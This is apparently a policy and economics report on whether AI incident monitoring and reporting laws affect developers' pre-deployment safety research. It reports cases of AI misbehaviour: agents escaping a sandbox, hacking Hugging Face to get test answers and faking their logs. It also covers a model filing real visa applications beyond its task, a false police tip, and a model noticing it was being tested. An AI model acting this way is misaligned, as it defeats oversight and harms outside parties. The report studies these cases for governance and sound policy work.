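# Does monitoring AI incidents after release change investment in safety research before release?

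## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some safety work before release. They test what a system can do, look for ways it fails and try to train those failures out. After release, journalists, volunteers, regulators and the companies themselves keep track of what goes wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that public databases have recorded more than 9,000 incidents since 2016 in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A few governments now require developers to report the most serious ones. The question is whether systematic records of these harms lead developers and funders to put more or less effort into safety before the next release, and whether they lead them to study different problems.

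Monitoring incidents after release could increase or reduce investment in safety research before release. A developer that expects its failures to appear in a public record under its name has a reason to find them first. But good monitoring also makes it easier to learn about faults from customers. If a company can count on hearing about a fault within days, and can then patch the model for every user at once, some of the testing it would have done before release starts to look unnecessary. It may release sooner and repair later, a trade-off that economic theory can state exactly. Both pressures may well act on the same firm. Monitoring may also have no effect, because nobody with a research budget reads the reports.

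### Research before release, monitoring after it

Pre-deployment safety research is work done before a system's release to find, understand or reduce the harm it could do. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), robustness (getting it to behave well under strange or hostile inputs), evaluation, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, gives an example. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, evaluated Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 and noticed that the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not serve as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This work counts as research because it revealed a new problem, which is how to test a model that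 recognises tests. Running an old benchmark to complete a release checklist is closer to quality control. The line between research and quality control is blurry, and most data on spending or staff cannot show where it falls.

Post-deployment incident monitoring means systematically collecting, reporting and analysing harms and failures of AI systems already in use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes its two purposes as detecting incidents and keeping enough technical and organisational context for someone to work out why they happened. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) uses a broader term that also covers which products contain a given model and how people use them.

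For example, in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked at conversations in which US users sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how many times the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, and found two full matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They judged that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, so nearly all of that total must come from a few entries that each describe many conversations.

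In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the EU AI Act's category of "serious incident" mostly covers harm that has already happened.

Several incidents of 2026 are borderline cases, because they happened while developers were still training or testing a model. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, would count such events if they led to harm, since its definition covers the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. California's law on frontier models is narrower in one respect. It counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. A developer whose model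 misbehaves during training may find the evidence in its own logs, and the people who read those logs may work near the researchers. A quick reaction to that kind of event is therefore weak evidence that the developer would react the same way to outside reports about a product already on sale.

### Amount and direction

Monitoring could change the amount of safety research a developer does, its direction (which problems it addresses), or both. If a laboratory moves ten of its fifty safety researchers from research on robustness to research on self-harm, only the direction changes, so total headcount would not show the change.

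This does occur in practice, at least in neighbouring work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) followed independent security researchers after the launch of Project Glasswing, under which software vendors used AI to search their own code for flaws. The outside researchers were as likely as before to be active in a given month. They moved away from the code that the vendors were now searching and towards other code. (The trigger was a programme launch and not an incident, so the study bears on how researchers reallocate their effort and not on what monitoring does.)

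Public measurement of a product's failures can steer a company's effort in a similar way. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) re-tested face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii after an outside audit had published its error rates. Within seven months of that audit, all three companies had released new versions. Errors on darker-skinned women, the group for which the software had done worst, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. *Saving Face* (2020) tested companies on a wider set of tasks. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task on which both had by then faced a public audit, and large gaps remained on other tasks. The paper cautiously suggests that audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the auditors test. These are product repairs, and nobody outside the companies knows how much research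 went into them.

A shift in research investment can be good or bad, depending on which work loses funding. Incident records contain only harms that have happened and that someone noticed, so a laboratory that followed them closely might neglect a danger that has not yet caused an incident.

### From a recorded harm to a changed research plan

For monitoring to affect research, a series of things has to happen:

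1. Somebody records a harm.
2. Somebody attributes it to a particular product, which means establishing that the product contributed to it.
3. The finding reaches a person with a budget.
4. That person gains a reason to act (cost, law, reputation), or learns something about what to study.
5. The research changes.

An incident can give a company a reason to act, knowledge, or both. A lawsuit gives it a strong reason to act but may teach its engineers nothing, while a well-documented near miss can teach them a lot and cost the company nothing. Incident databases were largely meant to provide knowledge. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, wanted past failures to appear in later safety tests, and expected researchers to cite incidents that their methods might have prevented. *The California Report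 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the related argument that reporting can reveal harms that no regulator thought to specify in advance. My guess is that knowledge mostly affects the direction of safety research, while cost, law and reputation mostly affect the amount.

The chain can break at any step. People may not notice a harm, or may notice it but never trace it to a product. If someone reports it, the relevant manager may never open the database that holds the report. This is hard to tell from outside, though a public reply from the company is at least a sign that it knows about the incident. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 48 incidents with such replies from the AI Incident Database. Sidhu and colleagues say that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning, and Stein and colleagues point to healthcare, where incident reporting works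 best when standard corrective actions follow.

Sometimes nobody has a reason to act even when an incident has been recorded and attributed. Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with the risks that the responsible companies listed in their filings to the US securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases where a system had malfunctioned or been attacked, but in only 2% of cases involving harms such as disinformation or the concentration of power. They argue that the gap exists because harms of the second kind fall on the public at large, so hardly anyone can make the company pay for them. This is plausible, but it remains an interpretation because they observed filings and not costs.

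A company can also respond well to an incident without doing any research. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases the sensible response is to apply the known method, and a flat research budget afterwards would not show that the company was indifferent.

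Evidence for one link in the chain does not establish the others. A study of company filings can help show whether news of a harm reaches the people who assess a firm's risks. A count of safety papers measures only the end of the chain and cannot show what caused a change.

### Why a rise in research after an incident proves little

Suppose a chatbot harms someone in March, newspapers report it, and by December the developer has doubled its research on that kind of harm. To know whether the incident caused the increase, we would have to know what the developer would have done that year without it. This alternative, which nobody can observe, is called the counterfactual.

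The problem is unusually bad in AI because almost everything is growing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives 149 recorded incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Any other quantity that rose over those years will correlate with that series, whether or not the two are related. The counts are also hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Wider use alone could increase incidents and, through revenue, research budgets.

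The number of recorded incidents can rise even as the danger falls. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that entries in the AI Incident Database increased after the robotaxi firm Cruise was suspended in October 2023, while official records showed the firm's collisions falling to almost nothing. The entries increased because the press was writing about Cruise. Safety research can also add to the incident record. Of the twelve chatbot entries that Mengesha and colleagues found for 2025, three were reports of safety tests.

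A trend in company filings can easily be mistaken for companies learning from their failures. Between 2022 and the first half of 2026, the share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company had never disclosed fell from 68% to 26%. But when Allmendinger and colleagues checked the incidents where the company had not disclosed the risk beforehand, they found that only 9% had led to disclosure by the next regular filing. Disclosure had risen across many types of risk at once after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests that companies were responding to a common shock rather than learning from particular incidents.

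The effect of monitoring incidents is distinct from the effect of the incidents themselves. A widely reported death might change a company's research plans even if no incident database existed. To attribute a change to monitoring, one has to compare a world where somebody systematically records a harm with one where the same harm happens and nobody does.

### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

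Researchers cannot usually assign monitoring to some companies at random, but they can look for a natural experiment, an outside event, such as a rule change, that affects some companies but not similar ones. The standard way to analyse one is difference-in-differences. In an invented example, a government orders chatbot makers to report incidents, but not image generator makers. The figures are average yearly spending per company on pre-deployment safety research, in millions of dollars.

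| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot makers (must report) | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Image-generator makers (need not report) | 8 | 12 | +4 |

Difference-in-differences estimates the rule's effect by subtracting the change in spending at companies the rule did not cover from the change at companies it did. Spending rose from 10 to 16 million dollars at covered companies and from 8 to 12 million at the others, so the estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 2 million dollars per company. A before-and-after comparison of only the covered companies would give 6 million.

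The subtraction assumes that, without the rule, spending in both groups would have risen by the same amount, not the same percentage. Image-generator makers increased their spending by half. If chatbot makers would also have grown by half, they would have reached 15 million without any rule, and the effect shrinks to 1 million. Spillovers would make the estimate too low. If image-generator makers read the chatbot reports and start testing more, the rule raises their spending too.

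Groups can also be changing at different rates before the event being studied. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that part of the shift it measured may continue an earlier trend. Part may also arise because the researchers were selected by their activity in 2024, and people chosen after a busy year tend to slow down anyway. In the face-analysis study, Raji and Buolamwini tested two companies that the original audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos, and both had higher error rates on darker-skinned women than any of the audited firms. But they had no earlier measurement for either company, so they could not compare the changes at all.

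As of November 2026, no published study appears to have made this kind of comparison for AI incidents and safety research, or to have tested the causal question directly in any other way, though this report may have missed an economics working paper. *Whose Risks Count?* has the closest design. It covers 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after. Only 23 of them, about 1%, led the company to revise its description of the risk to refer to the particular technology, product or harm. But a company's statements to investors are weak evidence of what its researchers are doing, and the sample excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

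## What AI incident reports record and leave out

Volunteers and research groups build public databases of how AI systems fail in use, mostly from news stories. Governments hold the reports that some laws require from developers, and developers have their own logs, user complaints and bug reports. Records that could teach a safety researcher more about the cause of a failure are usually available to fewer people.

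### Public databases

Anyone can submit an entry to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to admit. Sidhu and colleagues report that the database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search the web for media reports and classify them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents by cause (including whether the harm was intentional and when it arose) and by type of harm, with seven broad domains and 24 narrower ones.

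Incident databases are good for showing that a kind of failure exists, including kinds that someone designing tests might not have thought of. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) mentions a camera system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, and fraudsters who used face-swapping software to get past a financial identity check.

Incident databases are much worse at explaining failures than at recording them, because journalists rarely learn what went wrong inside a system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) says that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn about safety. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, it notes, so the companies that understand the failures best are mostly absent from that group. According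 to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow harms that affect many people a little. A laboratory that used these databases to set its research priorities would therefore be guided partly by what the English-language press chooses to cover.

### What a yearly count measures

The yearly totals attract the most attention, and they are the hardest part to use. Each one is the product of the three quantities that a raw count mixes together:

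recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

Press attention affects the last of these. The AI Index's total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. The growth rates for use and recording in the table below are invented, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Growth in use | Growth in the share of harms recorded | Implied change in harms per use |
|---|---|---|
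| 0% | 0% | +55% |
| 20% | 0% | +29% |
| 100% | 0% | −22% |
| 20% | 50% | −14% |

A 55% rise in the incident count is consistent with several explanations. If use stayed flat, the systems became much more dangerous, and a developer would have good reason to spend more on safety research. If use doubled, each use became safer, although total harm still rose by 55%. If newspapers also became more interested in AI stories, most of the rise could be due to increased coverage.

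Mengesha and colleagues try to get around this by estimating harm and use separately and comparing how fast each grows. A constant reporting bias does not affect the comparison. If the press reports one case in a hundred in both years, the ratio between the years is still right, but if press interest falls in between, the ratio is wrong. They call a harm "escalating" if harm per use is rising while use holds steady or grows, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is not, which suggests that existing safeguards work. The method gives no answer where experts cannot narrow an estimate to within a factor of a hundred. In their interviews, people from government safety institutes, companies, civil society and academia consistently wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe, which cannot be determined from a raw count.

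### Logs and complaints inside companies

Developers see far more than the databases record. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated monitoring. Filters screen prompts and answers in real time, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other software periodically searches the stored logs. These records can show what a user asked, what an AI agent did step by step and what permissions it had at the time. Researchers need this detail to reproduce a failure and work out how to prevent it.

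Automated monitoring still misses many incidents. Yan and colleagues (2025), whose result Sidhu and colleagues cite, studied production incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. Production incidents usually include ordinary engineering faults such as outages, so the share of harmful outputs that people report could be quite different. It may well be higher, since bad advice to a worried user often doesn't set off an alarm the way an outage does.

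Two cases from 2026 fit this picture. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic detected only in late September. In the other case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion on its own. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that this happened days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

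Information about a failure can also be split between companies. A business that builds a product on another company's model may receive the complaints while the developer holds the model's logs, so neither has a full record of what happened. Outside researchers usually see neither the complaints nor the logs unless a company publishes them.

### Reports that laws require

A reporting law could lead companies to share some of this detail with outsiders. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identified seven choices in designing a reporting system. One is whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable. The designer also decides who submits and receives reports, whether the reports cover safety, rights or security, and how far a danger must have developed before it qualifies for reporting. Reporting can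 be voluntary or compulsory, and the reporter can be named, confidential or anonymous. The recipient may then share the information, disclose it publicly, order an audit or take regulatory action.

The threshold for reporting an incident and the follow-up to the report probably matter most for safety research, because they determine whether a report exists and who learns from it. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026.

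| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights duties, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No duty to publish |
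| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
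| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours | The state | No duty to publish |
| US federal practices (October 2026) | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Three federal agencies | Depends on the agencies |

Article 73 is not yet producing reports of this kind. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives its original start as August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and an amending law has postponed the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Substantial reporting should therefore begin only after those dates.

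The duties on general-purpose models already apply. The AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Its signatories, including OpenAI, have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Office has also opened an anonymous inbox for insiders and a complaints channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These measures bring information to regulators, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the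 two kinds of EU report go to different bodies, which have no mandate to combine them or share them publicly.

California's law has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for large developers. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this harm as ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its own developer. Amendments to the bill had restricted some categories to incidents that result in harm, according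 to a California Assembly committee analysis.

Developers have to include very little in a report. According to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state's public-records law does not apply to these reports. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list does not include other developers or academic researchers. The office's yearly summary, which starts in 2027, must be anonymised and aggregated. Such a summary might show that deceptive models are a growing problem, but it is unlikely to help anyone reproduce one.

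This partly reflects the purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement it (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy and says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York's law copies California's definition, so its threshold is just as high. Illinois also has a law with the same definition. The 72-hour deadline for New York in the table comes from Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, a secondary commentary.

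The newest US federal rules have a much lower threshold. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Hoefer reports that it then put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices the next day. These cover near misses as well as "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving do not count as control incidents.

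For example, one of Anthropic's models was asked to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online, and it filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody was hurt, so an ordinary harm-based rule would probably miss this, but it looks like a control incident. Under the federal practices, developers should also preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Hoefer expects the reports to give evaluators real behaviour to test for, but that depends on developers sending them and agencies passing them on.

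### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena recount that the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online and then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

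At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena's analysis helps explain why. Nobody had been injured and the financial damage was small, so only the deception clause could apply. It requires that the model deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls, which was debatable because the agents might simply have used every means they had. The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, which was arguably the case because OpenAI was testing hacking, not escape. Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest condition to satisfy.

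Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated, and that reports are meant to start that investigation. Later events support their objection. In late August, more than two weeks after the hearing, the evaluation organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is directly relevant to whether the agents deceived their developer.

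Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their respective hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applied. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Next Web notes that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, but OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released.

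The notification led the AI Office to review the documents that the two companies had volunteered. It judged them insufficient and requested information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Formal reporting has been uneven since. OpenAI filed an EU report after its agents hijacked a German wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the company had filed none for another incident, known as RubyGems.

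Researchers at other laboratories learned about the Hugging Face incident from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's account and from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI allowed that investigation voluntarily and set its limits. Mission Local reports that it covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the problem. California did not apply its reporting duty, so that duty cannot explain whatever OpenAI changed afterwards. Questions from a regulator in Europe may have added some pressure.

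The case has prompted proposals for wider laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance research organisation, makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
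4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, meaning legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

If reporting covered near misses and internal testing, incidents like this one would be much more likely to reach a regulator. Sharing the lessons matters more for research at other laboratories than reporting to a regulator does. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share them routinely, so a laboratory can comply fully while its competitors repeat its mistake.

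A panel convened by Governor Newsom proposed in November that California widen its incident reporting and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposals would need legislation to become binding.

### Why companies may avoid written records

Even a well-designed law can only collect what companies write down. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records to a shared system. After eight years, he writes that this has not happened as he hoped, and he puts much of the blame on liability. A person who sues a company for damages has to show harm, and in a US lawsuit they can demand the company's internal documents through a procedure called discovery. An honest, detailed incident report describes that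 harm, so it is useful to the claimant's lawyers as well as the company's engineers.

McGregor thinks the legal danger of documenting incidents is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases pending. OpenAI also faces more and more product-liability suits. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have the strongest reason not to document them. Many still collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

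His argument rests on his experience and on reasoning about incentives, and nobody has measured how much goes unwritten. The events of 2026 offer evidence on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of embarrassing failures, so fear of litigation does not always prevent disclosure. But Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI published its account, which made silence less attractive. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, which may make other companies more reluctant to disclose failures.

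McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. A developer might then add a safety test without circulating a document about the person whose injury prompted it. This could work well for the product, but it would make the effect of incidents on research almost impossible to see from outside. Not finding a link between an incident and a research project would therefore be weak evidence that no link exists.

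He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because governments have long shared information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the types of incident and create a path to federal reporting, which would start as voluntary. Beginning with security would delay reporting on harms that involve no security flaw in the usual sense, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

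Safe harbours address the legal risk more directly. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a prosecutor would want to establish. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This reassurance is weaker than a safe harbour, since a claimant could presumably still use the facts in the report. Wei and Heim find that systems which pursue both learning and accountability are rare, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to report. They suggest separate systems for the two goals, with aviation's voluntary reporting as one model for learning.

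The case against safe harbours is that liability also motivates safety research. A company that could escape the consequences of a failure by reporting it would have less reason to prevent it. A narrower protection could cover only the report and leave injured people free to sue on other evidence. That would keep most of the legal pressure on companies while removing some of their reason to stay silent. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot seems right, because nobody yet knows how much more companies would record with protection.

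## Theory: when measuring harm should raise or lower research before release

Economic theory can show what determines whether the pressure to prevent failures matters more than the option of repairing them later, but not which matters more at any real company.

### A model of one developer

The following model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A developer spends x million dollars on research before releasing a product. The research reduces λ(x), the number of incidents a year:

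λ(x) = λ0·exp(−kx)

Here λ0 is the number of incidents a year without any research, and k measures how effective the research is. With k = 0.1 per $1 million, each extra million prevents about 9.5% of the incidents that remain, so returns diminish. Each incident costs the developer

B = qP + hT

where q is the chance that someone holds the developer responsible, P is the penalty (compensation, fines and lost customers), h is what the developer loses for each day the fault persists, and T is the number of days until it is repaired. The developer chooses x to minimise the cost of research plus a year's incidents, x + λ(x)·B.

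It should keep spending until the last dollar of research saves exactly one dollar of incident costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 = kλ0B·exp(−kx), and therefore

x* = (1/k)·ln(kλ0B)

Monitoring affects research through B. It raises q, because people trace more incidents to the product, and it shortens T. Research rises only if B rises, which happens when the penalty times the increase in q exceeds the daily cost times the number of days saved.

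Suppose λ0 is 2 incidents a year and P is $50 million. Better monitoring raises q from 0.2 to 0.6 and cuts T from 60 days to 20.

| Daily cost of a fault (h) | Monitoring | Cost per incident (B) | Research (x*) | Incidents a year | Days of unrepaired faults a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | Weak | $70m | $26.4m | 0.14 | 8.6 |
| $1m | Strong | $50m | $23.0m | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| $0.2m | Weak | $22m | $14.8m | 0.45 | 27.3 |
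| $0.2m | Strong | $34m | $19.2m | 0.29 | 5.9 |

Monitoring substitutes for research before release when a fault costs the developer $1 million a day, reducing research spending by $3.4 million, but complements it when a fault costs $0.2 million a day, increasing spending by $4.4 million. Monitoring leaves spending unchanged when a fault costs $0.5 million a day.

Less research before release can leave the public better or worse off, depending on how quickly each incident causes harm. In the high-cost case, the number of incidents rises by 40%, but the total time that faults go unrepaired falls by more than half. The public is better off if the harm builds up day by day, as with a chatbot that gives slightly wrong tax advice. If each incident kills someone on the first day, the public is worse off, because even quick repair comes too late to save that person.

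In the model, monitoring increases research mainly on harms that currently cost the developer little. A fault that takes a product offline costs the developer money every day whether or not anyone reports it, so h is large. When a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, the user and their family bear most of the harm, and the developer may lose nothing until someone connects it to the product. In such cases, better attribution affects research much more than faster repair does.

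The effect also depends on who sees the results of monitoring. A company's private logs mostly shorten T, while a public record mostly raises q. In the high-cost case, cutting T to 20 days alone would reduce research spending from $26.4 million to $17.9 million, while raising q to 0.6 alone would increase it to $28.9 million. A study that combined the two kinds of monitoring could therefore find no effect even if each had a large one.

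Some harms may cost the developer too little for monitoring to change its spending on safety research. With these numbers, a developer whose cost per incident is below $5 million does best by spending nothing on research. Monitoring that raised the cost from $1 million to $4 million would therefore leave research at zero. Disinformation may be one such harm.

Whenever research has diminishing returns, a higher cost per incident justifies at least as much research as before. This result does not depend on the exponential formula, which determines only the amounts.

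### Releasing early and repairing later

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) studied this trade-off in ordinary software, modelling a company that can release a product with bugs and patch it afterwards. The cost of a patch is mostly fixed, because copying it to another customer costs almost nothing. The later version of the paper explains that a vendor with a larger market therefore has more reason to release early with more bugs and fix them later.

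Competition can strengthen the shift from testing before release to repair afterward. When Arora and colleagues added a second company to their model, the company offering customers greater value released earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but also invested more in patching. Its customers benefited from getting the product sooner and from better support. A monopolist released later and with fewer bugs than was best for society, so some shift from testing to repair can be desirable, at least when a patch can end the damage the bugs cause.

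A chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers fits this model fairly well, because one update reaches every user. Developers that publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can release a corrected version, but they cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Monitoring shortens T much less for these developers, so the case for more research before release should be stronger, provided that someone can still trace the harm to their model. Tracing it may well be harder once other people have modified the model.

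According to *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011), patches can benefit society whatever kind of loss customers suffer, as long as they are cheap to install or develop. But how well liability works depends heavily on how losses differ between customers.

### What liability theory adds

The standard economic account of liability comes from Steven Shavell's work on accident law. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties could reduce it, any party that isn't liable will tend to invest too little. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites research that usually identifies AI developers as the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and says that operators can do less as models become more autonomous. If the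 law still exempts the developer, even a perfect incident record may hardly change q.

The market can still give developers some reason to invest in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells language model access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider benefits from safety only because it can negotiate higher fees for a safer model.

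Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A plausible reason is that a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the value its safety work creates. If incident reports name only the travel agencies, the pressure on the model's developer comes through those fees, and it may be weak. (Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.)

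*Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992) models safety research directly, as a search. A company pays for one trial design, learns how likely that design is to injure a user, and then either sells it or pays for another. Safer designs cost more to manufacture, and buyers may not know how safe a product is before they use it.

When buyers cannot tell how safe a product is, the company's liability determines whether it looks for safer designs or cheaper, less safe ones. Suppose a riskier design saves $2 a unit in manufacturing. If it adds $3 a unit to the compensation the company expects to pay, the company looks for safer designs. If it adds only $1, the company may use research to find a cheaper and less safe design. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a very safe drug made from a rare plant. Its maker might develop a much cheaper synthetic version that is somewhat less safe.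 An increase in research on a product's risk is therefore not necessarily an increase in safety research.

They also find that, when liability is high enough to make safety worth pursuing, companies do less research on average if buyers cannot observe safety. A company with a safe product then has to prove it, which it can do by charging a low price and selling a large volume. A company that expected many injury claims could not afford to do this. But the low price reduces the profit from being safe, so another round of research is worth less.

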